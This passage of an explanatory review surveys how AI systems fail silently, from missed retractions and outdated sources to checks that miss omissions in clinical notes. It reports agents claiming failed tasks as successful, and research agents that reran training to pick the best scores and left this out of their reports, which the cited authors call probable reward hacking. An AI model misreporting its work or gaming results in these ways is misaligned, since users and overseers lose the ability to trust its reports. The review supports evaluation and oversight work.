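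Models usually fail to identify retracted papers, even when the retraction came well before their training ended. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention online. All the papers had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training cut-offs, but the models described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. Their responses often noted that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied only on the text provided.

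Web search can fix this, but results vary. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to its article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to 5, and none of the tools noted a retraction. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tested tools on one well-publicized retracted paper. This time, ScholarQA and one of Elicit's search modes flagged the retraction, while SciSpace, scite and others summarized the paper without a warning. A famous retraction is probably easier to detect because many web pages discuss it.

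*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so the others may have avoided some retracted papers because they didn't find them, not because they were more cautious.

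*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well a system handles retractions:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\text{all citations that support a claim}}$$

An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper that it doesn't flag, scores 0.9. Retractions are so rare overall that a system citing papers from across the literature may score about 0.998 without checking for them. The score is more useful on disputed topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

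Lawyers face a similar problem when a court overrules an earlier decision. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether five models could identify the cases a US Supreme Court opinion had overruled, given its full text. The dataset has 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% correctly and GPT-5 71%, even though the answer was in the text each time. Some errors were omissions. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, but one model named only one, which could leave a lawyer relying on the other. When asked directly whether one case had overruled another, GPT-5 wrongly said no for 55 of the 236 pairs.

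### Do dates and version links help?

A publication date alone helps surprisingly little, because it shows when someone wrote a document, not when its advice stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals. They gave models the same old text and asked the same question as of two dates, one before the advice changed and one after. A model that uses dates well should give the old answer for the first date and the new answer for the second. They scored each model by

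$$G = \text{old-answer rate while valid} - \text{old-answer rate after replacement}$$

so a perfect score is 100 points, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The larger models could apply an end date almost perfectly once the prompt stated it. But someone has to know the end date and record it. Many organizations publish a new guideline without marking the old one as withdrawn, and copies on other websites may never get the update.

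#### Favouring recent documents

A search system can instead lower the score of older documents. One common method multiplies a document's relevance score $s$ by a factor that shrinks with its age $a$:

$$s' = s \cdot e^{-a^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls. If $\sigma$ is one year, a document from last month keeps nearly all its score, but a two-year-old document keeps only about 14%. A two-year-old safety rule that is still in force could then rank below a recent newsletter that barely mentions the subject.

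Ouyang and colleagues measured this trade-off with a similar age penalty. The penalty reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five search results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current document from 87% to 70%.

An and colleagues rewrote the instructions given to a reranker, which improved rankings on changing facts with less harm to other questions than an earlier method that adds an age score. The earlier method raised the ranking score on changing facts from 62 to 78 out of 100, but cut it from 61 to 40 on questions where age didn't matter. The best new instruction for changing facts reached 79 and lost less than two points on the other questions.

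All these methods need reliable dates. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when a reranker favoured recent text. The benefit was small when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push outdated text up the ranking.

#### Linking versions

A collection can also record which document replaces which. Stuhlmann and colleagues built a system that works out which version a question is about and searches only that version. On 869 questions about software documentation, with GPT-5.4 mini writing the answers, a standard RAG system got 40.5% right. Filtering by version raised this to 85.5%, and the full system, which also stores a list of changes between versions, reached 94.4%. On 547 questions about amended UK laws, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 74.8%.

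The stored changes matter for questions such as "When did this feature appear?" because the documentation for each version describes what exists, and often no page mentions that a feature is new. Without the list of changes, the model had to guess from the pages it retrieved, and about 88% of the system's failures on questions about changes were confident wrong answers rather than abstentions.

The system treats versions as a single sequence. Software companies often maintain several versions at once, so "the previous version" may refer to more than one of them. The legal test also leaves out the date a law takes effect. If parliament amends a law in March and the change applies from October, the newest text is the wrong one to use in June.

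#### Retiring old notes and showing dates

To keep an agent's notes current, Yadav has the system retire an old note when a new one gives a different value for the same subject and property. This cut the rate of outdated answers from 15–40% to 0–3% when the model had to answer. The rule works well for statements like "the service runs on port 8080", but ordinary prose is harder to divide into subject, property and value. Also, in the tests, only the order of arrival showed which note was current. A system that relies on that order would retire a correct value if someone uploaded an old file late.

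The easiest remedy is to show dates in the answer. Stuhlmann and colleagues recommend showing the document and version behind every retrieved passage, and MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* calls for date stamps and automatic retraction warnings. The library says AI-generated summary tables often don't indicate that a study has been retracted, so readers may miss the retraction unless they open the article. None of the experiments above tested whether readers act on the dates they see.

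The date also has to be the right one. In the price example, "price list valid from 1 January" would have reassured the manager, while "copied last Friday" would have given them a reason to check with the supplier. A medical guideline that has been replaced could have been copied today, so the reader would need to know when it was published and whether a newer one exists.

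## How do agents report wrong results and unfinished tasks as done?

An agent working from the outdated €40 price could have ordered the parts as well as analysed the budget. Agents act in other systems, read the responses to their own actions, and write the report that their users rely on. Users often have nothing to check the report against, because they handed over the task to avoid watching each step.

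In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that confirms a changed reservation and a $686 refund, although the database has no record of either. Advani calls it a false success when an agent claims a task is done but the state of the outside system shows that it isn't.

### How often do agents claim success after failing?

Advani studied recorded runs from tau2-bench, a customer-service test for AI agents. In each run, a simulated customer asks for something, such as a flight change, and the agent handles the request by calling tools. A program then compares the final state of the system with the state the task requires.

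The study covered 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those the agent claimed success in its final message. In another 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish, handed the customer to a human or was still asking whether to proceed. The final message was ambiguous in the remaining 361.

| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure, handed over or asked to proceed | Ambiguous |
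|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all success messages were false, and about 12% of those in retail.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, and only 15 failures ended in a false success. The agent may have made fewer false claims because the customer could contradict it, or the customer's checks may have exposed problems before the agent wrote its last message. But telecom was the only domain with a second party who could check, and its tasks differed from the others in other ways, so Advani treats the effect of these checks as a hypothesis.

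The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen's written reasoning tended to include arguments that the requested action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

Advani sorted the closing messages with text patterns, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as claims of success and phrases such as "I'm unable" as admissions of failure. A person who checked 200 of the sorted messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels. That check left out the ambiguous messages, some of which may also be false successes.

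A second test, AppWorld, avoids this problem because its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field. They work in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. The agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded verdict. Advani excluded two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished. The models were old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the figure may not apply to current ones.

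The share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88%, compared with 70% on the hardest. In a typical false success, the agent looked up information such as payment cards or past transactions, changed nothing and reported the task as done.

Newer models still make false claims, though the evidence comes from a very different kind of task. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot, using camera images and feedback from the robot. An agent ended an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a separate program checked the result. Each agent made 75 attempts. Claude Opus 5 took the test twice, once with the researchers' harness and once with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

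| Agent | Failed attempts | Failures claimed as successes | Share of all success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 3 (15%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5, researchers' harness | 38 | 13 (34%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 (27%) | 27% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to check work reported as "done". The middle column makes Opus 5 look somewhat better than it was, because many of its failed attempts hit a limit on time or tool calls before it could make a claim. When it gave a verdict on a failed attempt, it claimed success about half the time. The counts are small, and some false claims may come from misreading a camera image.

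### Why do other models believe the claim?

A common way to monitor agents is to use an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to assess the output of the first. Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench. Each judge read records of runs and estimated whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{a random false success gets a higher failure score than a random real success})$$

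The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64, on a scale where a coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. The judges were tested with five kinds of prompt, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn. Three of them were also given the full specification, which listed the actions the agent should have taken, but still none scored above 0.64.

Advani argues that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. Regardless of the actual outcome, three judges gave runs with phrases such as "successfully" failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure.

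The closing message can be only part of the explanation, though. Removing it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Judges may also struggle to work out from a long record what the database should contain.

Advani reports that judges did no better on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54, but that test can't show much about their accuracy. The judges assessed whether the agent had completed the task, and the AUROC measured how well their scores separated false successes from admitted failures. The right answer was "no" in both groups, so a perfect judge would have scored them the same, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

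#### Detectors that count words

Much simpler programs did better on tau2-bench. They count words and two-word phrases in a run, give more weight to unusual ones, and learn from labeled examples which ones tend to accompany a false success. One such detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks not in its training examples. A neural network with 184 million parameters did about as well. The word counter takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

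The detectors had an advantage over the judges because they were trained on labeled runs of the same test. The evaluation could also be circular, since Advani used phrases such as "has been" to label the false successes, and the same phrases were among the detector's strongest clues. But removing the 30 strongest clues barely changed the detector's score, and a version that didn't use the closing message did almost as well. The detector was therefore picking up more than the labeling rule, though it isn't clear exactly what.

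The detector transferred poorly between settings. When trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored below 0.7 on average. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting raised one version's score to about 0.8, so a company would need to collect some confirmed false successes of its own before relying on this method.

Advani also estimated how well the detector would choose runs for a person to check. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were false. Advani reports that the best judge found only 13% at the same rate, but the two figures don't seem comparable. The published numbers imply that nearly half the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the detector's, so flagging 10% of the judge's runs could have found at most about a fifth of the false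 successes among them. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the failures are.

### How an error message became a news story

An agent can also write a false report because the software around it passed along the wrong material. Several of the 22 incidents that Wu recorded in a personal assistant happened this way. One of them began with a single malformed character:

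1. A nightly job sent about 290 of the user's notes to a language model in batches and asked it to pick out interesting signals. The malformed character cut a request short, and the server returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
2. The script printed its error messages to the same channel as the model's answers. The next part of the program therefore saved the error text as if it were a finding.
3. A second model call was supposed to look for connections among the findings. It received error messages instead and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis was invented.
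4. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". Nothing in the digest indicated that a request had failed. Wu later added several protections, the most important of which was a tiny change that made the script send error messages to a separate channel.

Wu describes three other fabrications. In one, an automated alert ended up in the chat history, and when the user later asked about something else, the assistant told them to change a security setting on their Mac. In another, the assistant read a list of research papers related to the user's project and announced that the project had released a new version. In the third, a weekly review failed, and backup code, not a language model, sent leftover headings in its place and recorded that the model had done the work. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection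 for weeks.

The incidents stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and saved a note about it under a file name reserved for the system's control messages. The note caused the assistant to answer every message with a short code meaning that nothing needed attention. Another component removed that code before delivery, as designed, so the user received no replies.

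In the 60-day case, a backup to an external drive was failing because the operating system was blocking access. It also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. A tool that can't distinguish finding nothing from being denied access gives an agent the same false reassurance.

People discovered most of these failures only by reading the output. Wu later reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing audit could not have fully caught any of them in advance. Checks added afterwards would largely have prevented 13 of the 15 from recurring. Sixty-seven checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

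The assistant's operators, Wu and Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents without an independent reviewer. Claude also helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu has published the incident reports and code, so others can check the counts and the chains of events. The frequencies come from a single system and may not apply to others.

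### How a false belief passes from step to step

The error text in Wu's example caused harm because a later step treated it as a finding. A false belief or assumption can also guide an agent's actions without appearing in its final report. *"Tiny" Silent Hallucinations in Agentic AI* proposes the term "silent hallucination" for such a belief or assumption. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common silent hallucinations are.

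Many systems divide a task among several agents, each of which works from the others' messages. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a later agent can adopt a false claim either by stating it outright or by relying on it without stating it. In the invented headphone shop, one agent might read the old help page and report that customers have 60 days to return an item. A second agent then writes "Refund approved", and a third sends the money. The approval depends entirely on the 60-day period but doesn't mention it, so a check that searches the second agent's message for false statements about the return period will find none.

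Repetition makes adoption more likely. In a simplified version of Xie and colleagues' model, an agent reads $k$ messages that contain the same false claim, and each message has a chance $\beta$ of leading the agent to accept it. If these chances are independent, the probability that the agent adopts the claim is

$$1 - (1-\beta)^k$$

The researchers estimated from experiments with planted errors that, in a network of agents without a central coordinator, an agent has about a 37% chance of adopting an error after one message ($\beta \approx 0.37$). After three messages, the chance rises to $1 - 0.63^3 \approx 75\%$. All three messages may repeat one agent's mistake, so someone reading the exchange may take the agreement as confirmation even though only one agent looked anything up.

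Other agents are much more likely to correct an error if they have better information. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in systems built from three Qwen models. The agents answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the same false information, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

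Adding agents therefore gives little protection against a bad shared source, such as an outdated search index or one of the databases Dip and colleagues found that ignore a misnamed filter and report success. A more capable model may not solve the problem either. The largest Qwen model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its multi-agent systems still lost 21 to 33 points when the false information was shared.

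Passing an answer along a chain can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three agents revised an answer in turn, on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, an automated score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, which suggests the revisions removed some true details along with the doubtful ones.

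A later agent can recognize an earlier agent's mistake about DNA because models learn a good deal about DNA in training. But they don't learn in training whether a particular customer's refund went through, so a later agent can correct a false claim about the refund only by checking the payment system.

Omissions can also pass from one agent to another. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* looked at security requirements that went missing at one stage of a programming task and traced them through the later stages.

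Correct information may also come too late to stop an agent from making things up. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes a study that gave agents instructions they couldn't satisfy. The agents invented outside problems and even system crashes, and giving them accurate information partway through a session didn't correct the behaviour.

### When research agents overstate their results

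Agents sometimes give misleading reports even though their own records show that they recognized the problem. The research group Epoch AI found this when it tested whether agents could invent a new way to train AI models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans had recently invented that neither model had seen.

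Sol and Fable 5 both wrote reports implying that they had succeeded, but Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Epoch AI credited it with 15% after excluding gains made outside the task's rules and adjusting for much slower training.

Part of the apparent improvement came from luck. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, and the agents reran nearly identical training and benefited from the better results. Suppose a useless method's scores vary randomly around the old method's average, following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected advantage of the best run is then:

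| Number of runs | Expected advantage of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $0.56\sigma$ |
| 5 | $1.16\sigma$ |
| 10 | $1.54\sigma$ |

An agent that makes ten runs and reports only the best one can show an improvement without having improved anything. The reported score is real and appears in the log, so readers also need to know about the other nine runs to judge the result.

Both agents recognized in their working records that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training). In its final report, it mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol didn't mention them in its report. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score by means that defeat the purpose of the task, but they say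 it is unclear how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

The agents also exaggerated how new their methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail without making clear that those mechanisms did little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. According to Owen and Bye, the reports misled mainly by omission rather than by saying anything directly untrue. The researchers therefore had to check every result against the underlying work, which removes much of the benefit of giving research to an agent.

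Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Neither fully solved the task. The change that Fable 5.1 presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score. Astra got the highest score with a method based on part of SDPO. Its report didn't mention SDPO, although Astra had searched the code it was given for that name.

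## Why do automated checks pass these outputs?

A company that uses AI for thousands of notes or customer requests a week can't have people redo all the work, so it relies on automated checks. Most of these test for crashes, malformed data or false statements, and an output can pass all of them even when it is dangerously incomplete.

In an invented consultation about a sore throat, the conversation establishes ten facts that belong in the note, including the patient's penicillin allergy and her son's cold last week. The doctor prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic that is safe for her. The AI scribe's note states eight of the facts correctly but leaves out the allergy and the son's cold. Without the allergy in the note, the next doctor to treat her may well prescribe penicillin.

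| Check | What it can catch | Why this note passes |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime and error codes | Crashes, timeouts, rejected requests | Every request succeeded |
| Format validation | Missing fields, wrong types of data | The allergy field holds an empty list, which is a valid list |
| Unit tests | Wrong behaviour in cases that somebody wrote a test for | The tests use sample consultations, not this one |
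| Similarity to a reference text | Notes that differ a lot from a human-written one | Two missing facts change only a few words |
| Groundedness score | Statements that the transcript doesn't support | The transcript supports all eight statements |
| LLM judge | Mostly false or unsupported statements | Nothing in the note is false |

A stricter format check could reject an empty allergy field, but that might make things worse, because the model could pass the check by writing "no known allergies".

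### Passing tests can hide security flaws

Automated checks should work best on computer code, since a test can run the code and compare the result with the right answer. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* measured what this leaves out when agents write or repair code with security problems. Seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o mini, attempted 150 tasks, and the researchers put each of the 1,030 usable results through four levels of checks:

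1. Is the code valid Python?
2. Does it pass the available functional tests?
3. Does a program that searches code for risky patterns find a serious one?
4. Does the code get a high score for exploitability, for example because text from a user can reach a dangerous command?

Most development teams would see only the first two results. The researchers found 252 programs that passed both checks but raised an alarm at level 3 or 4. After reading the code, they confirmed the 170 silent failures mentioned earlier.

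In one task, a program built a command from a user's input and ran it, so an attacker could add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but it left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

Omissions were the largest group, at 82 of the 170 failures. In another 52 cases the agent introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it added a defence that an attacker could get around. Some of the systems had a second agent review the code, but the review didn't help in the confirmed cases. For example, one planning agent left out the rule that users could open files only in a permitted folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the result after checking that the program had all the requested functions.

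The 170 failures don't give a failure rate for coding agents in general, because the researchers picked security tasks and, in later rounds, looked for particular kinds of failure. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model. But the count leaves out any flaw that the two security checks didn't flag.

### Comparing a note with a reference text

Developers can't test prose by running it as they can with code, so they often compare an AI-written text with a human-written one. ROUGE, a common score, counts the words and phrases the two texts share. BERTScore compares their meanings using embeddings. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* that both scores measure how similar the texts are but don't identify what is missing. If an AI scribe's note is identical to a 150-word reference note except that it omits "allergic to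 penicillin", it still contains 98% of the reference's words.

The reference may be incomplete too. Hossain and colleagues worked with recordings of rehabilitation sessions, where the therapists' notes contained about one word for every thirteen spoken. An AI scribe scored against these notes loses points for including a true and useful fact that the therapist left out, and for missing something the therapist wrote down but nobody said aloud.

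### Groundedness and completeness

A more direct approach is to split the output into separate statements and check each one against the source. This gives the groundedness score:

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{statements in the output that the source supports}}{\text{all statements in the output}}$$

Completeness starts from the source instead:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{relevant facts in the source that appear in the output}}{\text{all relevant facts in the source}}$$

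The sore-throat note contains eight statements, and the transcript supports all of them, so the note's groundedness is $8/8 = 100\%$. The consultation established ten relevant facts, so the note's completeness is $8/10 = 80\%$.

The completeness score shows that something is missing, but not how much it matters. A note that kept the allergy but left out the son's cold and one other minor detail would also score 80%. Measuring completeness also requires a list of the relevant facts, which is probably one reason groundedness is the more common check.

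Groundedness checks can be quite reliable within their limits. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that splits a summary of a hospital stay into statements, searches the patient's record for facts relevant to each, and has a language model decide whether the record supports it. In one example, an AI-written summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock. The record showed that doctors had inserted the tube for a procedure, and the system marked the statement as unsupported.

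The researchers collected 13,290 statements from summaries about 100 patients and had three clinicians label each one. On AI-written summaries, the system's best results matched the clinicians' final verdict for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of the smaller claims a model made by splitting sentences up. Clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims, so the system did about as well as a clinician would.

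Most statements in these summaries were supported, though, and those are easier to judge. When at least one clinician thought the record contradicted a statement or only partly supported it, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. Selecting statements this way over-represents disagreement, but a checker has to judge these statements correctly to be useful.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't address omissions. The AI-written summaries had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for the clinicians' summaries. A groundedness score can't show whether the shorter version left out anything important. The system also treats every entry in the record as true, so a summary that repeats an outdated entry would pass.

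### Can an LLM judge notice an omission?

A developer can ask an LLM judge whether anything is missing from an output. LLM judges did badly at recognizing agents' false claims of success, but those judges had to work out what a database should contain. Checking a clinical note is easier because the judge can read the whole transcript alongside it.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that each had exactly one planted error. They also produced the census of scribe errors. They have a commercial interest in the result because their company, Composo, sells evaluation tools, and they designed the method they recommend. But one of the judges that performed poorly came from Composo's own production system, and they have published the test notes, the prompts and the judges' decisions.

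#### How they built the test

The researchers needed notes with known omissions. Public collections pair recorded or simulated consultations with clinicians' notes, which developers often use as the answer key. When the researchers had language models compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one.

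More than half the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts. Others turned a possibility into a certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The audit was strict, and the clinicians may have left out many of the facts on purpose. But a scribe that left out the same facts would still get full marks when graded against these notes, so they couldn't be used to check for omissions.

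The researchers built their own key from the transcripts:

1. A language model listed the facts that each transcript established, without seeing any note. They tried this on consultations that they had written themselves and whose facts they therefore knew. In the 27 lists that passed a quality check, the model had found 646 of 650 facts.
2. Other models audited the list, and the researchers used it to correct and complete the clinician's note. This became the clean version.
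3. They made a flawed copy of the clean note by removing one fact, adding a false one or altering a true one.
4. For the newer omission pairs, two families of language models checked that each removal had worked and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact completely was difficult. The last check rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place.

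This produced 500 pairs of notes. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main test used 495 of the pairs.

#### What the judges missed

The researchers tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model. The versions differed in whether the judge looked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination:

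$$D = P(\text{flawed note scores lower than clean note}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{both score the same})$$

A judge that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The version that did best on omissions gave the flawed note a lower score in 43% of pairs and the same score in 41%, so $D \approx 0.43 + 0.41/2 \approx 0.63$.

On added or altered content, the eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94. On omissions they scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

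Even 0.63 overstates how useful the judge would be, because in practice it would have only one note and no complete copy to compare it with. When given single notes, the same version flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Two versions that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes, enough false alarms that a clinic would soon ignore them.

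The choice of model makes some difference. When the researchers repeated two versions with a Gemini model, they scored 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content but only 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. The better version flagged about 20% of single notes with an omission and 2% of complete ones, which shows a modest ability to detect omissions. The GPT model had run with its reasoning switched off, but the Gemini model couldn't, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the extra reasoning.

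### Five remedies that didn't solve the problem

Fox and colleagues tested the changes a developer would probably try first. The middle column shows how much each one affected paired discrimination on omissions.

| Change to the judge | Change in $D$ | Effect on single notes |
|---|---|---|
| Look for missing content as well as unsupported content | +0.05 on average | More omissions caught, but more false alarms |
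| Give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict | +0.05 on average | Fewer omissions caught and fewer false alarms |
| Combine eight answers instead of using one | +0.04 on average | Little change |
| Add an explicit instruction to report omissions | +0.05 | Catches rose from 13% to 26%, with false alarms at 12% |
| Have software rewrite the prompt automatically | −0.02 and +0.004 in two final tests | No real gain |

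The fourth change involved Composo's own production judge, whose prompt included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line didn't help. The judge caught 16% of the omissions with it and 13% without it. The judge improved only when the researchers told it to report clinically significant omissions, and even then it raised too many false alarms to be usable.

Scoring instructions can hide omissions from people as well. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) had language models answer difficult medical questions. In one question, a patient with ten days left of an anxiety drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly asks for a schedule for reducing the dose. The model warns of the danger but declines to give a schedule.

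An evaluation with a detailed protocol found harmful omissions in 551 responses, but an LLM judge with a simpler rubric gave 477 of them (86.6%) a score of zero for omission harm. Two physicians using the same rubric as the judge agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras therefore attributes the problem to the rubric, which limits the penalty for a refusal that refers the patient to usable help elsewhere, and expects a better judge using that rubric to have the same problem. Because the detailed evaluation also used a language model, the 86.6% reflects the difference between the two evaluations' results and isn't a confirmed miss rate.

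Giving the judge more time to reason helped more than any of the five changes in the table, but the benefit depended on the prompt. On a smaller set of pairs, it raised a plain judge's score from 0.57 to 0.67 but barely helped a judge given a carefully written omission prompt with eight examples. Reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered content, so omissions remained harder to detect.

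### Why an absence is hard to find

Fox and colleagues think automated judges miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to check. If a note leaves out an allergy, no sentence in the note prompts the judge to look for it.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, had already found this weakness in language models outside medicine. They gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing, a task that a very simple program can do perfectly. For example, if the original lists 117, 121, 125 and 129 and the copy lists 117, 125 and 129, the answer is 121.

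The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71% on a score that falls when a model misses a removed line or lists one that is still there. It scored 95% on number sequences and 87% on poems, but only 31% on changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested found nearly all the inserted lines.

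Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss removed lines because these leave no tokens for the attention mechanism to pick up. To test this, they marked each gap in the copy with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look. A judge of clinical notes can't use such markers, because someone would first have to know where the gaps are.

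Those models are more than a year old, and the test involved only simple deletions. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found a related weakness in newer models that read images. It showed nine models pictures of objects with an essential part edited out and asked whether the part was visible. The models answered correctly for 50.6% of these pictures on average, compared with 97.6% for people. With the original pictures, every model was right at least 94% of the time. The cause may be different here, since a model may rely on which parts a familiar object usually has.

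Models are also better at judging single items than at producing a complete list. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and a simple rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. The models judged each word separately in one task and had to list every word that fit in the other. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with model size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The same models did both tasks, so differences in knowledge don't explain the gap.

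A reviewer can find a missing item only by thinking of it first. When models reviewed lists with planted mistakes, they detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

But when given time to reason, GPT-5.1 listed the words almost as accurately as it judged them. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning closed the gap when a simple rule defined the right answer, but did so less reliably when models had to write tests for code. No simple rule defines which facts from a consultation belong in the note, so reasoning alone may not be enough there either.

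### Listing the facts first

If a judge struggles to find omissions because they leave no text to examine, a developer can give it specific facts to check. The system first lists the facts the transcript establishes, then asks whether each one, such as a penicillin allergy, is in the note, instead of asking whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

The first works in separate steps. One model lists the facts, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. Another removes weak entries and grades how serious it would be for the note to omit each remaining fact. A judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

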